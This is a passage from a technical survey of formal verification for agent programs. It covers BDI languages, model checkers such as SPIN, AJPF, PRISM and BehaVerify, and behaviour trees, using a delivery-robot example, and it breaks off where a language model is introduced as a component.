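Memory can also help an agent. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2016) describes a memoryless robot that searches a grid for a missing person by always heading for the farthest point it can see and reach. In one 3 × 3 layout, it travels back and forth between two corners forever. A robot that remembered where it had been could choose an unvisited point instead. The paper also notes that a policy can imitate a fixed plan only if the states also record the plan's progress.

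### Open choices

A program can also leave a decision open. In the following version, both plans apply when the robot is at base with less than a full battery (a third plan, omitted here, ends the delivery at the site):

```
+!deliver : at(base) & not battery(3) <- charge; !deliver.
+!deliver : not at(site)              <- move; !deliver.
```

Here the choice rule returns the set {charge, move} at (base, 2) and (base, 1) and a single action everywhere else, so the product is an MDP. Its success probability ranges from 0.972, if the robot always moves, to 0.99, if it always charges when possible. The requirement of 0.98 lies between these values, so the two plans alone do not determine whether the robot meets it.

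The result depends on the interpreter's plan-selection function. If it takes the first applicable plan in the order of the text, the program above succeeds with probability 0.99, but swapping its two plans lowers this to 0.972. If it chooses between them with equal probability, the program succeeds with probability 0.983 and passes. Coelho and Nogueira (2014), in *Probabilistic Selection in AGENTSPEAK(L)*, propose making Jason, a popular AgentSpeak interpreter, choose among intentions by maximising expected utility instead of using its default method. This would make each program a different decision mechanism without changing its code.

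In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues keep such choices open for the agent language CAN. Each state of their MDP consists of the agent's pending events, beliefs and partly executed plans. The MDP has a separate action for each event the agent could take up, each applicable plan and each intention it could advance. A model checker can then compute the highest and lowest probabilities of success, and a strategy that achieves the highest. The highest probability applies to the running agent only if someone builds that strategy into its interpreter. In *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues instead let the agent select plans and intentions with given probabilities, which corresponds to a choice rule that returns a distribution.

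In the CAN model, an action's possible outcomes are changes to the agent's beliefs, each with its own probability, so the beliefs also serve as the environment model. The delivery robot's belief that it is halfway would therefore always match its position. The product in this section keeps beliefs and environment separate, so it can represent a robot that is wrong about where it is.

### Translating between policies and plans

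Another approach translates an agent program into a policy and verifies the policy, or derives a program from a verified policy. Simari and Parsons worked out mappings in both directions. In their terms, an intention is a state the agent has committed to bringing about, and a plan is a fixed sequence of actions for reaching it. A plan obeys a policy if each action is the one the policy prescribes for the state the agent expects to be in when it takes that action.

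Simari and Parsons prove that, under strong assumptions, every plan a BDI agent forms obeys the optimal policy. In a deterministic, fully observable world, the agent must always select the highest-reward intention and the highest-reward plan, and break ties in the same order as the policy. When actions can fail, both selections must maximise expected utility. For a partially observable world, the proof replaces states with probability distributions over states. Simari and Parsons acknowledge that these assumptions are restrictive, and that an agent with an optimal policy does not need plans because it can execute the policy.

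They also give a procedure for extracting a plan from any policy, optimal or not. It follows the policy from the current state, assumes that every action has its most likely outcome, and stops at a state where the value reaches a local maximum. That state becomes the intention. If the battery is full at the start, the recharge rule and the always-go rule both give the plan "move, move", because they differ only after a failure, even though only one of them meets the requirement. A robot that executed this plan once and then stopped would deliver only if both moves succeeded, which has probability 0.81.

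In the other direction, Simari and Parsons give each action on the plan's path a value that rises towards the goal, and give every other action zero. They then fill in the rest of the policy with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. For "move, move", moving gets the value 1 at (base, 3) and 2 at (halfway, 2). At (base, 2), charging leads back to the path and moving mostly leads away from it, so the resulting policy charges. This policy is the recharge rule, which succeeds with probability 0.99. The committed program also moves twice when all goes well, but it succeeds with probability only 0.972, so a proof about the translated policy would give the wrong result for the program.

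Simari and Parsons recognise part of this problem. They call such a policy a "snapshot" of the agent, which may become invalid when the agent switches intentions. To address this, they work out which intention the agent would adopt in every state and record the resulting action. This method still gives the recharge rule for the delivery program, because an agent that deliberates afresh at (base, 2) charges there. The translation is faithful to a committed program only if the state includes the current intention. Simari and Parsons say the complete mapping is of theoretical interest only, because producing it would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP.

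Pereira, Gonçalves and colleagues (2008) avoid this loss in *Constructing BDI Plans from Optimal POMDP Policies* by carrying the memory over. They start from a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only imperfect observations of the world. An algorithm computes an optimal policy as a graph. Each node contains an action, and each observation selects an arrow to the next node. The translation turns every node into an AgentSpeak goal. One plan for that goal performs the node's action, and further plans post the goal for the next node according to the observation. The current node is the internal state, the arrows are the update rule and the node's action is the choice rule. The translation copies the graph as it stands, so it should work equally well for a policy that is not optimal.

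Their example is the Tiger Problem, in which an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen before it opens a door, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time. The optimal policy has five nodes and opens a door only after hearing the tiger twice in a row on the other side. If two observations disagree, it starts again. The probability *x* of opening the right door therefore satisfies

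x = 0.85² + 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × x

which gives about 0.97. In 100 test runs, however, Pereira and colleagues report a success rate of 79.5 percent and attribute the errors to the imperfect hearing. Hearing errors alone should cause only about 3 percent of failures. The rules printed in the paper implement the graph correctly, so the fault may lie in the code that ran or in the way the researchers counted. Checking the product of the running program and the environment, which has only ten pairs of tiger position and node, could have narrowed down the cause.

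Plans are appealing because they remain usable in worlds too large to solve exactly. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons compared both approaches in TileWorld, a test environment. The MDP agents did consistently better in small worlds, but no longer did so when the world was too large to solve exactly.

### Is the definition too general?

Almost any program that reads inputs and produces outputs has internal states, an update rule and a choice rule, so meeting this definition does not show that a mechanism can be verified. Whether anyone can build the product depends on how many internal states the mechanism has and how much access the verifier has to them.

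The committed delivery program at most doubles the number of states, but larger agent programs can add far more. In the model of Archibald and colleagues, an agent with three possible events, ten possible beliefs and five possible intentions could have up to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, mental states, although a particular program may reach only a few of them. Language designers can keep the number down. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) simplifies the structure of AgentSpeak to make verification easier and proves that the resulting agents can be represented as Markov chains or MDPs.

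A language-model agent that keeps a complete log can have an unlimited number of internal states. Suppose such an agent controls the delivery robot and always happens to make the same choices as the recharge rule. After a failed move and a recharge, the robot is back at base with a full battery, but the log is longer. Each time this happens, the pair of world state and internal state is new, so the construction never finishes, even though the world has only a few states.

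A verifier can still settle the requirement by stopping early. The first attempt from a full battery succeeds with probability 0.891. A second attempt, after one recharge, adds 0.0891. The total, 0.9801, exceeds 0.98 whatever the agent does in the unexplored runs. This takes seven calls to the model, one for each pair in which the robot has to act. Stopping early would never settle a requirement of exactly 0.99, because each further attempt brings the total closer to 0.99 without reaching it. The verifier would then need a proof that older log entries don't affect the choice.

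The verifier needs access to the mechanism because the construction has to return to the same internal state and continue from it with different observations. For an agent program, that means saving and restoring the mental state. For a language-model agent, it means saving the full context and fixing any randomness in the answers. An outsider may be unable to do this if a provider keeps part of the context on its own servers. If the mechanism is deterministic and can restart, the verifier can instead replay the observations from the beginning and use the history as the internal state. Replay distinguishes the committed program's two visits to (base, 2), since one follows a failed move and the other does not. However, it makes the product much larger, because two histories count as different even when they leave the mechanism with the same memory. Without a way to restore or replay an internal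 state, the verifier can only sample whole runs.

Foster distinguishes systems that execute a policy fixed in advance from agents that generate their course of action at run time. The definition covers both, since Foster grants that the underlying model is a fixed function after training. The environment is harder to deal with, because the product requires a complete model of it and nobody has specified one for the tools and surroundings Foster's agents work with. An agent that books flights through a web browser fits the definition, but a verifier would first have to model how the websites respond.

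## Verifying programs written in agent languages

A verifier can query a policy to find out what it does in a given state. An agent program, however, needs an interpreter to run it, and the interpreter determines much of the agent's behaviour by selecting which event to handle next, which applicable plan to adopt and which intention to advance. Every method for checking agent programs therefore needs some version of the interpreter. Language designers usually describe the interpreter's behaviour in an operational semantics, a set of rules for how each step changes the agent's mental state. A verification result applies to the deployed agent only if the interpreter used in the check follows the same rules as the deployed one.

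### Translation into a checker's language

One of the earliest methods is to translate both the program and the interpreter into the input language of an existing model checker. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) did this for AgentSpeak, using the model checker SPIN, which reads models written in Promela and checks LTL properties.

The model checker SPIN needs a finite model, so AgentSpeak(F) is a version of AgentSpeak with fixed limits. The user sets in advance the maximum number of beliefs, pending events, adopted plans and unread messages an agent can have at once. Predicates can contain only constants and variables, which permits `battery(3)` but rules out `battery(level(3))`. A program also cannot post a goal with an unbound variable, which is how a subgoal usually returns a value, so it has to pass the value through the agent's beliefs instead.

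*Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, describes how the automatic translation works. Promela has no text strings, so the translator replaces every name with a number. It stores beliefs, events and messages in Promela's fixed-length queues. Each agent becomes a process that repeats four stages: it reads a message, updates its beliefs from the environment, looks for a plan for the oldest event, and executes one step of one intention. The process tries plans in the order they appear in the program and adopts the first applicable one. Each plan body becomes a procedure, with a counter that records which step comes next. The user writes the environment as a separate process, and SPIN explores every possible interleaving of the agents' stages.

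The fixed limits can cause trouble even for a very small program. In the previous section's program with two applicable plans, both plans end by posting the goal `deliver` again. Under this translation, a plan that posts a goal waits until the plan chosen for that goal has finished, so every charge or move adds another waiting plan. The robot can fail and recharge at base any number of times. SPIN therefore eventually reaches a run that exceeds the limit, and the verification stops with an error. The waiting plans have no steps left and do not affect what the robot does. The programmer can avoid them by using new battery readings as triggers:

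```
+battery(B) : at(base) & not battery(3) <- charge.
+battery(B) : not at(site)              <- move.
```

Every charge and every attempted move changes the reading and so produces a new event, and each plan ends after one action.

In the case study by Bordini and colleagues, one robot searches a 5 × 5 grid for two pieces of garbage and carries each to a second robot, which burns it. Model checking exposed a mistake in an early version of the program, where a plan without a guard made the robot behave inconsistently if it passed more garbage while carrying a piece. It also showed that a seemingly obvious property was false, namely that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage at its position, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. The property fails because the first robot may still be at the incinerator after the last piece burns, believing there is garbage there,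 and no more garbage ever arrives.

The researchers also translated AgentSpeak(F) into Java and checked the result with Java PathFinder (JPF). Using Java made the translation much simpler and most of the preset limits unnecessary, but the checks took far longer. Checking one property took almost 19 hours with JPF, compared with 66 seconds with SPIN. These figures are about twenty years old and come from an early version of JPF.

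SPIN and LTL do not depend on the agent language, but each new language needs a new encoding of its mental state and reasoning cycle. Whoever writes the encoding must also show that it matches the original interpreter. Yang and Holvoet (2024) object in *Model Checking of vGOAL* that this method checks an abstract version of the system rather than the real implementation.

### A shared layer for several languages

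Much of this encoding is similar across BDI languages, so it makes sense to share it. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues report that they first tried a single operational semantics for all the languages. This was too inflexible for some reasoning cycles, so they turned it into a toolkit, the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes from which a developer builds an interpreter.

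Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, give the full description. The AIL provides data structures for beliefs, plans and intentions, and about 40 rules for common steps such as perceiving or executing an action. The developer arranges these rules into the stages of a reasoning cycle and writes new ones where none fits. An intention is a stack of rows. Each row contains a step, the event that led to it and a guard that must hold before the step can run. After the delivery robot adopts its original charging plan, `charge; !deliver`, the intention looks like this (leaving out a column for variable bindings):

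| Event | Step | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| new goal `deliver` | charge | at base, battery not full |
| new goal `deliver` | post goal `deliver` | none |

AJPF, an extension of JPF, runs the interpreter, the agent program and a Java model of the environment together. It checks properties written as LTL formulas, which can also mention the agents' beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. JPF has its own Java virtual machine, which can save the state of a running program and return to it. AJPF normally lets an agent complete one reasoning cycle, checks the property, and continues. When it reaches a choice, such as which agent runs next or how an action turns out, it saves the state and follows one option. When the run ends or reaches a state that AJPF has already visited, AJPF returns to the last choice with an untried option.

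AJPF cannot recognise a repeated state if an irrelevant variable has changed. A counter of completed cycles, for example, would make every state look new, just as a growing log does for a language-model agent. Developers therefore mark such variables so that AJPF ignores them.

Dennis and colleagues added SAAPL, a small BDI language, in about one week and GOAL in about two. A GOAL program consists of beliefs, goals and conditional actions, which pair a condition on the mental state with an action. The researchers stored GOAL's beliefs in the AIL's belief base, derived its goals from the intentions, and represented its actions and conditional actions as plans. Most of the AIL's operations then worked without changes. The result, however, is a variant of GOAL's published semantics. The researchers did not prove the two equivalent, although they expected such a proof to be feasible, and they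 did not verify the Java code.

Interpreters can differ even in how they choose among applicable actions. GOAL's semantics leaves the choice open, while the AIL takes the first applicable action by default. In the previous section's program with two applicable plans, this choice alone determined whether the robot met its requirement, so a result obtained with the AIL's default may not hold for a robot that runs another interpreter.

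Developers can avoid the problem by deploying the interpreter that they verified. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster compare the choice between an AIL interpreter and the standard one to a choice between two C compilers, and they prefer the AIL version when certification matters. They acknowledge that standard interpreters are often faster and more up to date.

An interpreter written in Java can also connect to AJPF without using the AIL. Its developers must then define what counts as a belief or a goal and where a reasoning step ends. They also lose the AIL's measures for keeping the number of states small, so full verification may be impractical even for small programs. Because AJPF only requires agents to implement its interface, one system can contain agents written in different languages. The researchers verified such a system with agents in GOAL, SAAPL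 and Gwendolen, a language that Dennis and Farwer developed to test the AIL.

### What the early experiments measured

The 2011 case studies were small. In a contract net, a manager offers tasks to other agents in turn and accepts the first that volunteers. Dennis and colleagues verified that the manager eventually believes all its goals have been achieved. They also verified that the highest bidder in an auction eventually believes it has won. A more complicated version of the auction allows coalitions, so agents with 100 and 150 to spend can together outbid one with 200.

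The number of states depended on the property as well as the program. For a contract net with three bidding agents and one task, it ranged from 79 to 294. Checking that some agent will eventually have a certain goal or intention required the fewest states, and checking that one event always leads to another required the most. The number of states grew exponentially as the researchers added agents. No example had more than 500,000 states, but checking could still take hours.

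To compare AJPF with the earlier translations, the researchers rewrote the garbage robots in Gwendolen and checked the same property.

| Method | States | Time | Average time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak(F) in SPIN | 333,413 | 66 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| AgentSpeak(F) in JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes | 0.29 seconds |
| Gwendolen in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | 1.4 seconds |

AJPF needed a tenth as many states as the earlier JPF version but spent almost five times as long on each. This is probably because AJPF often executes a whole reasoning cycle, with many low-level Java instructions, between one recorded state and the next. JPF also changed between the two experiments, so the table cannot be used to determine how much overhead a shared layer adds. Dennis and colleagues conclude only that the general approach is unlikely to be less efficient than the language-specific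 Java translation.

All these times are historical, so they are a poor guide to how long the same checks would take now. The exponential growth in the number of states is a more lasting problem.

### A shared agent language

Reimplementing an interpreter in Java spreads its selection rules over many classes, which makes them hard to compare with a published semantics. *Verifying Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Programs* (Doan, Yao and colleagues, 2014) instead translates agent programs into another agent language, meta-APL, in which the selection rules are part of the program.

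A meta-APL program contains two kinds of rules. Object rules, much like plans in AgentSpeak, propose plans. Meta-rules determine what happens to the proposed plans, such as which become intentions and which intentions advance in the current cycle. Each cycle begins with perception. The program then applies its sets of rules in a fixed order, repeating each set until none of its rules apply, and executes one step of every plan that the meta-rules scheduled.

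For the delivery robot at base with two units, the object rules produce plans for both charging and moving. One meta-rule could adopt the charging plan whenever it is available, and another could adopt the moving plan only when there is no charging plan. The robot then follows the recharge rule. With the preferences reversed, it follows the always-go rule. The two interpreters that would run the same AgentSpeak program differently thus become two different meta-APL programs, whose rules make the execution strategy explicit. Alechina and colleagues had argued earlier that verifiers should take this strategy into account.

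Doan and colleagues check the translated programs with Maude, a tool that executes and analyses systems described by rewriting rules. The semantics of meta-APL and the Maude checker are the same for every source language, so supporting a new language means translating its programs and its strategy for selecting plans and intentions. Doan and colleagues proved their translations correct for Jason and for 3APL, another BDI language. This is stronger evidence of correctness than there is for the AIL version of GOAL. The proofs compare the translations with formal descriptions of the source languages, so they do not cover errors in the languages' interpreters. In preliminary experiments, the method took significantly less time than AJPF.

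### Exporting the explored model

Another way to save time is to explore the program separately from checking the property. AJPF already records the states it reaches and the transitions between them as a graph. Each state has a number and a list stating which of the property's basic propositions are true there. Dennis and colleagues write this graph to a file that another model checker can read, building on an idea Hunter and colleagues had applied to the Brahms language.

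The export to SPIN turns each state into a labelled position in a Promela program, with a jump to each possible next state. The probabilistic model checker PRISM also needs probabilities, which JPF does not record when it explores random choices. Dennis and colleagues therefore added a Java class for choices with stated probabilities. In normal operation, the class selects an option at random. Under AJPF, it tries every option in turn and attaches the probability to the corresponding transition.

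For the delivery robot, the environment would use this class to decide whether a move succeeds. If the robot runs the committed program from the previous section, then apart from intermediate reasoning steps and labels, the exported model would begin like this:

```
[] state=0 -> 0.9:(state'=1) + 0.1:(state'=2);
[] state=2 -> 0.9:(state'=3) + 0.1:(state'=4);
```

In state 0 the robot is at base with a full battery, and in state 2 it is at base with two units left after a failed move. In state 2 the robot still has its intention to move, so it tries again, and PRISM would compute a success probability of 0.972. If the program charged the battery there and then returned to its initial mental state, the second line would lead back to state 0 and the result would be 0.99. The file contains no plans or intentions, so PRISM doesn't need to handle the agent language.

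Dennis and colleagues measured the effect on time with a program that leads a formation of four satellites. They checked six increasingly complex properties, each stating that the leader never believes something bad has happened. The later properties require this only under added conditions, such as that whenever the leader has told a satellite its position, the leader eventually believes the satellite is maintaining that position.

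| Property | AJPF alone | Exploration and export | SPIN | Total with SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 2 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s | 13 min 9 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
| 4 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s | 18 min 29 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 6 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

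For a single property, exporting made almost no difference because exploration took nearly all the time. AJPF alone ran out of memory for function calls while building the automaton for property 6, but SPIN could still check that property. Exploration took longer for the later properties mainly because AJPF had to track more propositions.

Exporting the model saves time when it is reused to check several properties. Checking the first five properties separately in AJPF took about 80 minutes in total. The model for property 6 contains all the propositions that the others need, so one export and six SPIN checks should take about 23 minutes. However, the user has to know in advance which propositions will matter. A full export also prevents AJPF from stopping early, as it can when checking only that something eventually happens.

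The examples for PRISM involved an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a possible collision 90 percent of the time. AJPF by itself could check whether the aircraft evades a collision that it believes is coming. PRISM could also compute the probability that the aircraft evades an actual collision, which was 0.9. That result follows from the radar's reliability, so it mainly confirms that the export works. The models had between 16 and 408 states. AJPF took between 1 and 19 seconds to generate them, and PRISM took about 1.3 seconds for each.

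Yang and Holvoet compare this with about 0.14 seconds for a model in Storm and conclude that Storm performs much better. But Dennis and colleagues attribute most of PRISM's time on these small models to fixed overheads, so the difference may be a poor guide to performance on larger models.

A new agent language that already has an AIL interpreter needs no new exporter, and a new model checker needs only a new file format and any extra information specific to it. The exported graph records the behaviour of the AIL version, so any mismatch between the AIL interpreter and the original remains. Certification also becomes more expensive, since the authorities may require separate approval of the second tool.

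### Checkers for one language

A checker for a single language can build on that language's own interpreter. Yang and Holvoet describe an earlier tool that did this for a subset of GOAL. The interpreter generated the states, and a purpose-built checker searched them. The tool was faster than AJPF and a Maude-based checker on a blocks world, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks. But it had no way to reduce the number of states, and its developers had validated it only on single-agent systems. Later work translated single-agent GOAL programs into models for Storm or PRISM.

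Yang and Holvoet apply this approach to vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for systems with several agents. A vGOAL specification contains each agent's beliefs, goals and messages, along with rules for actions, communication and events. It can also include the probability of each action's outcomes and a list of safety requirements. An agent may have a queue of goals but pursues only the first, so a state of the model consists of every agent's beliefs and current goal.

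The translator starts from the initial state and calculates which actions and messages the rules allow. It updates the beliefs and goals to obtain the next states, and repeats the process until it has followed every possible execution. An agent's decisions depend only on its beliefs and current goal, so the translator reuses an earlier calculation when the same combination recurs with different goals waiting in the queue. It then either encodes the resulting transition system for NuSMV, which checks CTL properties, or adds probabilities to produce a Markov chain for Storm, which checks PCTL properties.

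A vGOAL state has no separate store of intentions. A delivery robot programmed in vGOAL would therefore reconsider at base after a failed move unless the programmer added a belief that it was already committed to moving. The translation would treat this belief like any other.

Yang and Holvoet prove that the models are equivalent to the vGOAL specification by showing that each system can match every step of the other. The translator and the vGOAL interpreter use the same decision-making implementation, so they are less likely to differ than if the interpreter were rebuilt in another system. However, an error in the shared implementation would affect both the robot and the model. Yang and Holvoet tested the process on a logistics system with three mobile robots. NuSMV and Storm would work just as well for another language, but that language would need its own translator and proof.

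*Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) uses bigraphs to model agents written in CAN, the language whose MDP models the previous section described. A bigraph represents a system as nested and linked nodes. Here the nodes stand for beliefs, events, plans and intentions, and rewriting rules reproduce the steps of CAN's operational semantics. The tool BigraphER applies the rules to generate a transition system. For the delivery robot, one rule would replace a pending `deliver` event with the plans relevant to it, and another would select a plan whose guard is true.

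BigraphER and the notation are independent of CAN, but the rewriting rules are specific to it. Archibald and colleagues prove that their encoding matches CAN's semantics. Their probabilistic versions add weights to the rules or leave some choices open, producing the Markov chains and MDPs discussed earlier. As with meta-APL, the proof is about the language's definition, so someone still has to check that the robot's software implements that definition.

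### Proof instead of search

All these methods enumerate states, which becomes impossible if there are infinitely many and impractical if there are too many. A proof can instead show that every possible action preserves some property. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2007) developed a logic for this purpose in *A Verification Framework for Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. Its basic statements have the form

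{φ} b {ψ}

which means that if φ is true of the agent's mental state before it attempts the conditional action *b*, then ψ is true afterwards. If a property is true at the start and every conditional action preserves it, it is true in every state of every run. The logic also has rules for proving that an agent eventually reaches a goal, under the assumption that no action is neglected forever.

Suppose the delivery robot has a battery of *N* units and follows the recharge rule. We want to prove that whenever it is at base, it has at least *N* − 1 units. Dennis and colleagues give the semantics of GOAL, in which an action has one definite effect on the beliefs, so the possible results of a move have to be separate actions in the proof. The property is true at the start because the battery is full. There are three cases to check:

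- Charging leaves the robot at base with *N* units.
- A successful move takes the robot away from base or closer to the site, so the property says nothing about the new state.
- A failed move keeps the robot at base only if it was there before. The recharge rule lets it move from base only with *N* units, so it has *N* − 1 left.

These three cases cover a battery of 3,000 units as well as one of three. A model checker that visits states one by one would need a separate search for each battery size. However, the proof does not show that the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.98, because it treats both results of a move as possible without assigning them probabilities. We also had to think of the right property, which is often difficult for larger programs.

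A person can make a mistake in such a proof, particularly when a program has many actions. *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (Jensen, 2021) formalises the framework in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step. The user still has to guide the proof, but Isabelle rejects mistaken steps. Isabelle is independent of the agent language, but a new language needs its own formal semantics and proof rules, and each new program needs its own proof. Isabelle does not check the code of the interpreter that runs on the robot, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the interpreter matches the formalised semantics.

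### A mechanism without beliefs or plans

The shared layer can also support mechanisms that are not BDI programs. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) extends AJPF and the AIL to a consequence engine, which receives a robot's possible actions, simulates the outcome of each, and removes those that its ethical rules reject. Another component chooses among the remaining actions. In the paper's example, a robot can intervene to keep a person from falling into a hole.

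A consequence engine has no plan library or intentions, so the AIL's standard reasoning cycle does not fit it. The researchers gave the engine its own data structures and rules. It labels each action with the predicted outcome for everyone affected and ranks the outcomes by severity. It then goes through the people and robots in a fixed order of priority, at each step keeping only the remaining actions with the least severe outcome for that person or robot. AJPF can explore this process much as it explores a BDI agent's reasoning cycle, since it only needs to run the mechanism step by step and evaluate the propositions in the property.

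The researchers could then verify that the engine selects the right actions given its predictions and ranking. This does not show that the simulator predicts outcomes correctly or that the ranking is morally right.

The delivery robot example shows how much a consequence engine depends on its simulator. Suppose a controller always prefers to move, and the engine removes an action if its simulator predicts that the robot will run out of power before it reaches the site. The simulator assumes that every move succeeds. When the robot is at base with two units of power, the simulator predicts that it will arrive, so the engine lets it move. With one unit, the simulator predicts that it will run out, so the engine removes the move action and the robot charges. The controller and engine together succeed with probability about 0.982, which meets the requirement, compared with 0.972 for the controller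 alone.

Now suppose the simulator underestimates battery use, at half a unit per move. It predicts that one unit is enough to reach the site, so the engine no longer stops the robot from leaving base with one unit. The success probability falls back to 0.972, below the required 0.98. The engine still applies its rule correctly to every prediction it receives, and AJPF would verify the same property of it whether or not the simulator is correct. To detect the error, the verifier has to run the engine and the controller in a separate environment model with the correct battery use.

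## Behaviour trees, language-model workflows and learned components

Like an agent program, a behaviour tree needs an interpreter to run it, but it has no beliefs or plans. The interpreter sends ticks down from the root, and sequences and selectors direct them according to whether each child returns success, failure or running. A condition never returns running, and an action returns failure if it cannot complete. Parallel nodes tick all their children and succeed when a set number of them have succeeded. Decorators have one child and alter its result, for example by swapping success and failure.

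Every tick starts at the root, so a check near the top of the tree can interrupt an action further down. Colledanchise and Ögren call this reactivity. A designer who knows that a finished step doesn't need repeating can use a node with memory, which skips any child that has already succeeded.

Memory in a single node can decide whether the delivery robot meets its requirement. Consider this tree:

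```
Sequence
    Selector
        Not at base?
        Battery full?
        Charge
    Go to site
```

"Go to site" attempts one move per tick and returns "running" until the robot arrives. Suppose the first move from a full battery fails. An ordinary sequence runs the selector again on the next tick, both checks fail, and the robot charges. The tree therefore follows the recharge rule, which succeeds with probability 0.99. A sequence with memory skips the selector, which has already succeeded, so the robot tries to move with two units left. The tree then behaves like the committed program, which succeeds with probability 0.972 and fails the requirement.

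The two versions may look the same in a diagram. Serbinowska and colleagues point out that libraries define the standard node types differently. A plain sequence in the Python library PyTrees corresponds to a reactive sequence in the C++ library BehaviorTree.cpp. BehaviorTree.cpp's sequence with memory has no counterpart in PyTrees. A verification result for a tree therefore holds only for libraries that define its nodes the way the verification assumed.

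### From a tree to a transition system

*Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour tree by its tree states, stored variables, possible inputs and transition function. The tree state records which node is active and what the others have returned. The stored variables, called the blackboard, are the tree's persistent memory. The tree state and blackboard together make up the tree's internal state under the general definition, so the product construction also works for behaviour trees.

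A direct translation has one transition for every node the tick visits. A tree with 100 nodes could then need more than 100 transitions for a single decision. BehaVerify avoids this with an encoding called fastforwarding, which turns a whole tick into one transition. Within a tick each node runs at most once, in an order fixed by the tree, so BehaVerify can write every node's status as a formula over the variables. For the tree above with an ordinary sequence, the result looks roughly like this while the delivery is under way:

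```
charging  := pos = 0 & bat < 3
next(bat) := charging ? 3 : bat - 1
next(pos) := charging ? 0 : {pos, pos + 1}
```

The braces mean that either value is possible. The nodes no longer appear, and the state consists only of position and battery. The version with memory needs one more variable, `ready`, which becomes true once the selector has succeeded. In that version, `charging` also requires `ready` to be false.

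BehaVerify passes the model to nuXmv, a model checker that handles LTL, CTL and invariants (conditions that must be true in every reachable state). One useful invariant is that the robot never stands at base with one unit or less. This holds for the ordinary sequence if the robot starts with a full battery. For the version with memory, nuXmv would return a counterexample with two failed moves in a row. nuXmv could not check the 0.98 requirement, because it treats both results of a move as possible without giving them probabilities. Checking that requirement would mean replacing the braces with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and using Storm or PRISM. Colledanchise and Ögren also describe how to convert behaviour trees into Markov chains when actions have random outcomes.

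Serbinowska and colleagues measured the effect of fastforwarding by running both encodings on binary trees of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes per check.

| Nodes | CTL, fastforwarding | CTL, node by node | LTL, fastforwarding | LTL, node by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53 s | 4.3 s | over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.2 s | over 5 min | 154 s | over 5 min |

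Both encodings gave the same verdict whenever the slower one finished. This comparison is more informative than those with other tools, because those tools use different node semantics. Serbinowska and colleagues also rebuilt a drone controller from another group's work. BehaVerify took 87 seconds to prove that the drone stays within its height limits, while the other group's tool timed out. Moving the tree's memory from its nodes to the blackboard cut BehaVerify's time to half a second and reduced the number of reachable states by a factor of about 80.

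The encoding assumes that nodes return instantly and that the environment changes only between ticks. BehaVerify also has no truly parallel nodes and no built-in way to represent how long a node takes, though a designer can represent a deadline by counting ticks on the blackboard. The tool can generate Python code from the same file that it verifies, and its developers have run such code on underwater vehicles and quadcopters.

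### What trees can express

The robot's first behaviour tree looked much like a list of rules. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins et al., 2020) reports that behaviour trees generalise both decision trees and teleo-reactive programs. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. The equivalent behaviour tree has a selector with one sequence per rule, in the same order, and each sequence contains the rule's condition followed by its action.

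A decision tree needs one step for each question. If the question is *C*, the "yes" branch is *A* and the "no" branch is *B*, the behaviour tree is

Selector( Sequence( C, A ), B )

and the designer translates *A* and *B* in the same way. For the recharge rule this gives:

```
Selector
    Sequence
        At base?
        Selector
            Sequence
                Battery full?
                Move
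            Charge
    Move
```

The construction is faithful only if every action returns running or success, never failure. Suppose the charger is broken and "Charge" returns failure when the robot is at base with two units. The inner selector then fails, the sequence above it fails too, and the tick reaches the last "Move". The robot sets off with a low battery, whereas the decision tree would have kept trying to charge.

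A behaviour tree can use an action's failure as a test, whereas a decision tree needs an explicit condition that predicts when the action will fail. If that condition is available, the decision tree can make the same choices, though it may need many more branches.

All three mechanisms need some memory to reproduce the committed program, because that program's choice at base with two units depends on its current intention. A finite state machine, which selects actions by moving between a fixed set of states, can have one state for each intention. A behaviour tree can store the intention in a blackboard variable such as `ready`. Iovino and colleagues conclude that behaviour trees and state machines can produce the same overall behaviour, since a tree can store the machine's current state on its blackboard. In practice they prefer trees, because a state machine with *n* actions can have *n*²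 transitions, and removing one action means revising every transition to it.

For verification, whether a mechanism has memory matters more than whether it is a tree or a state machine. The product contains the same states and transitions whichever of the two provides the variable `ready`.

### Replacing a part by its contract

So far the designer has written down every part of the tree. Now suppose that a language model makes the decision when the battery is low:

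```
Selector
    Sequence
        At base?
        Battery below full?
        Consult language model
    Move
```

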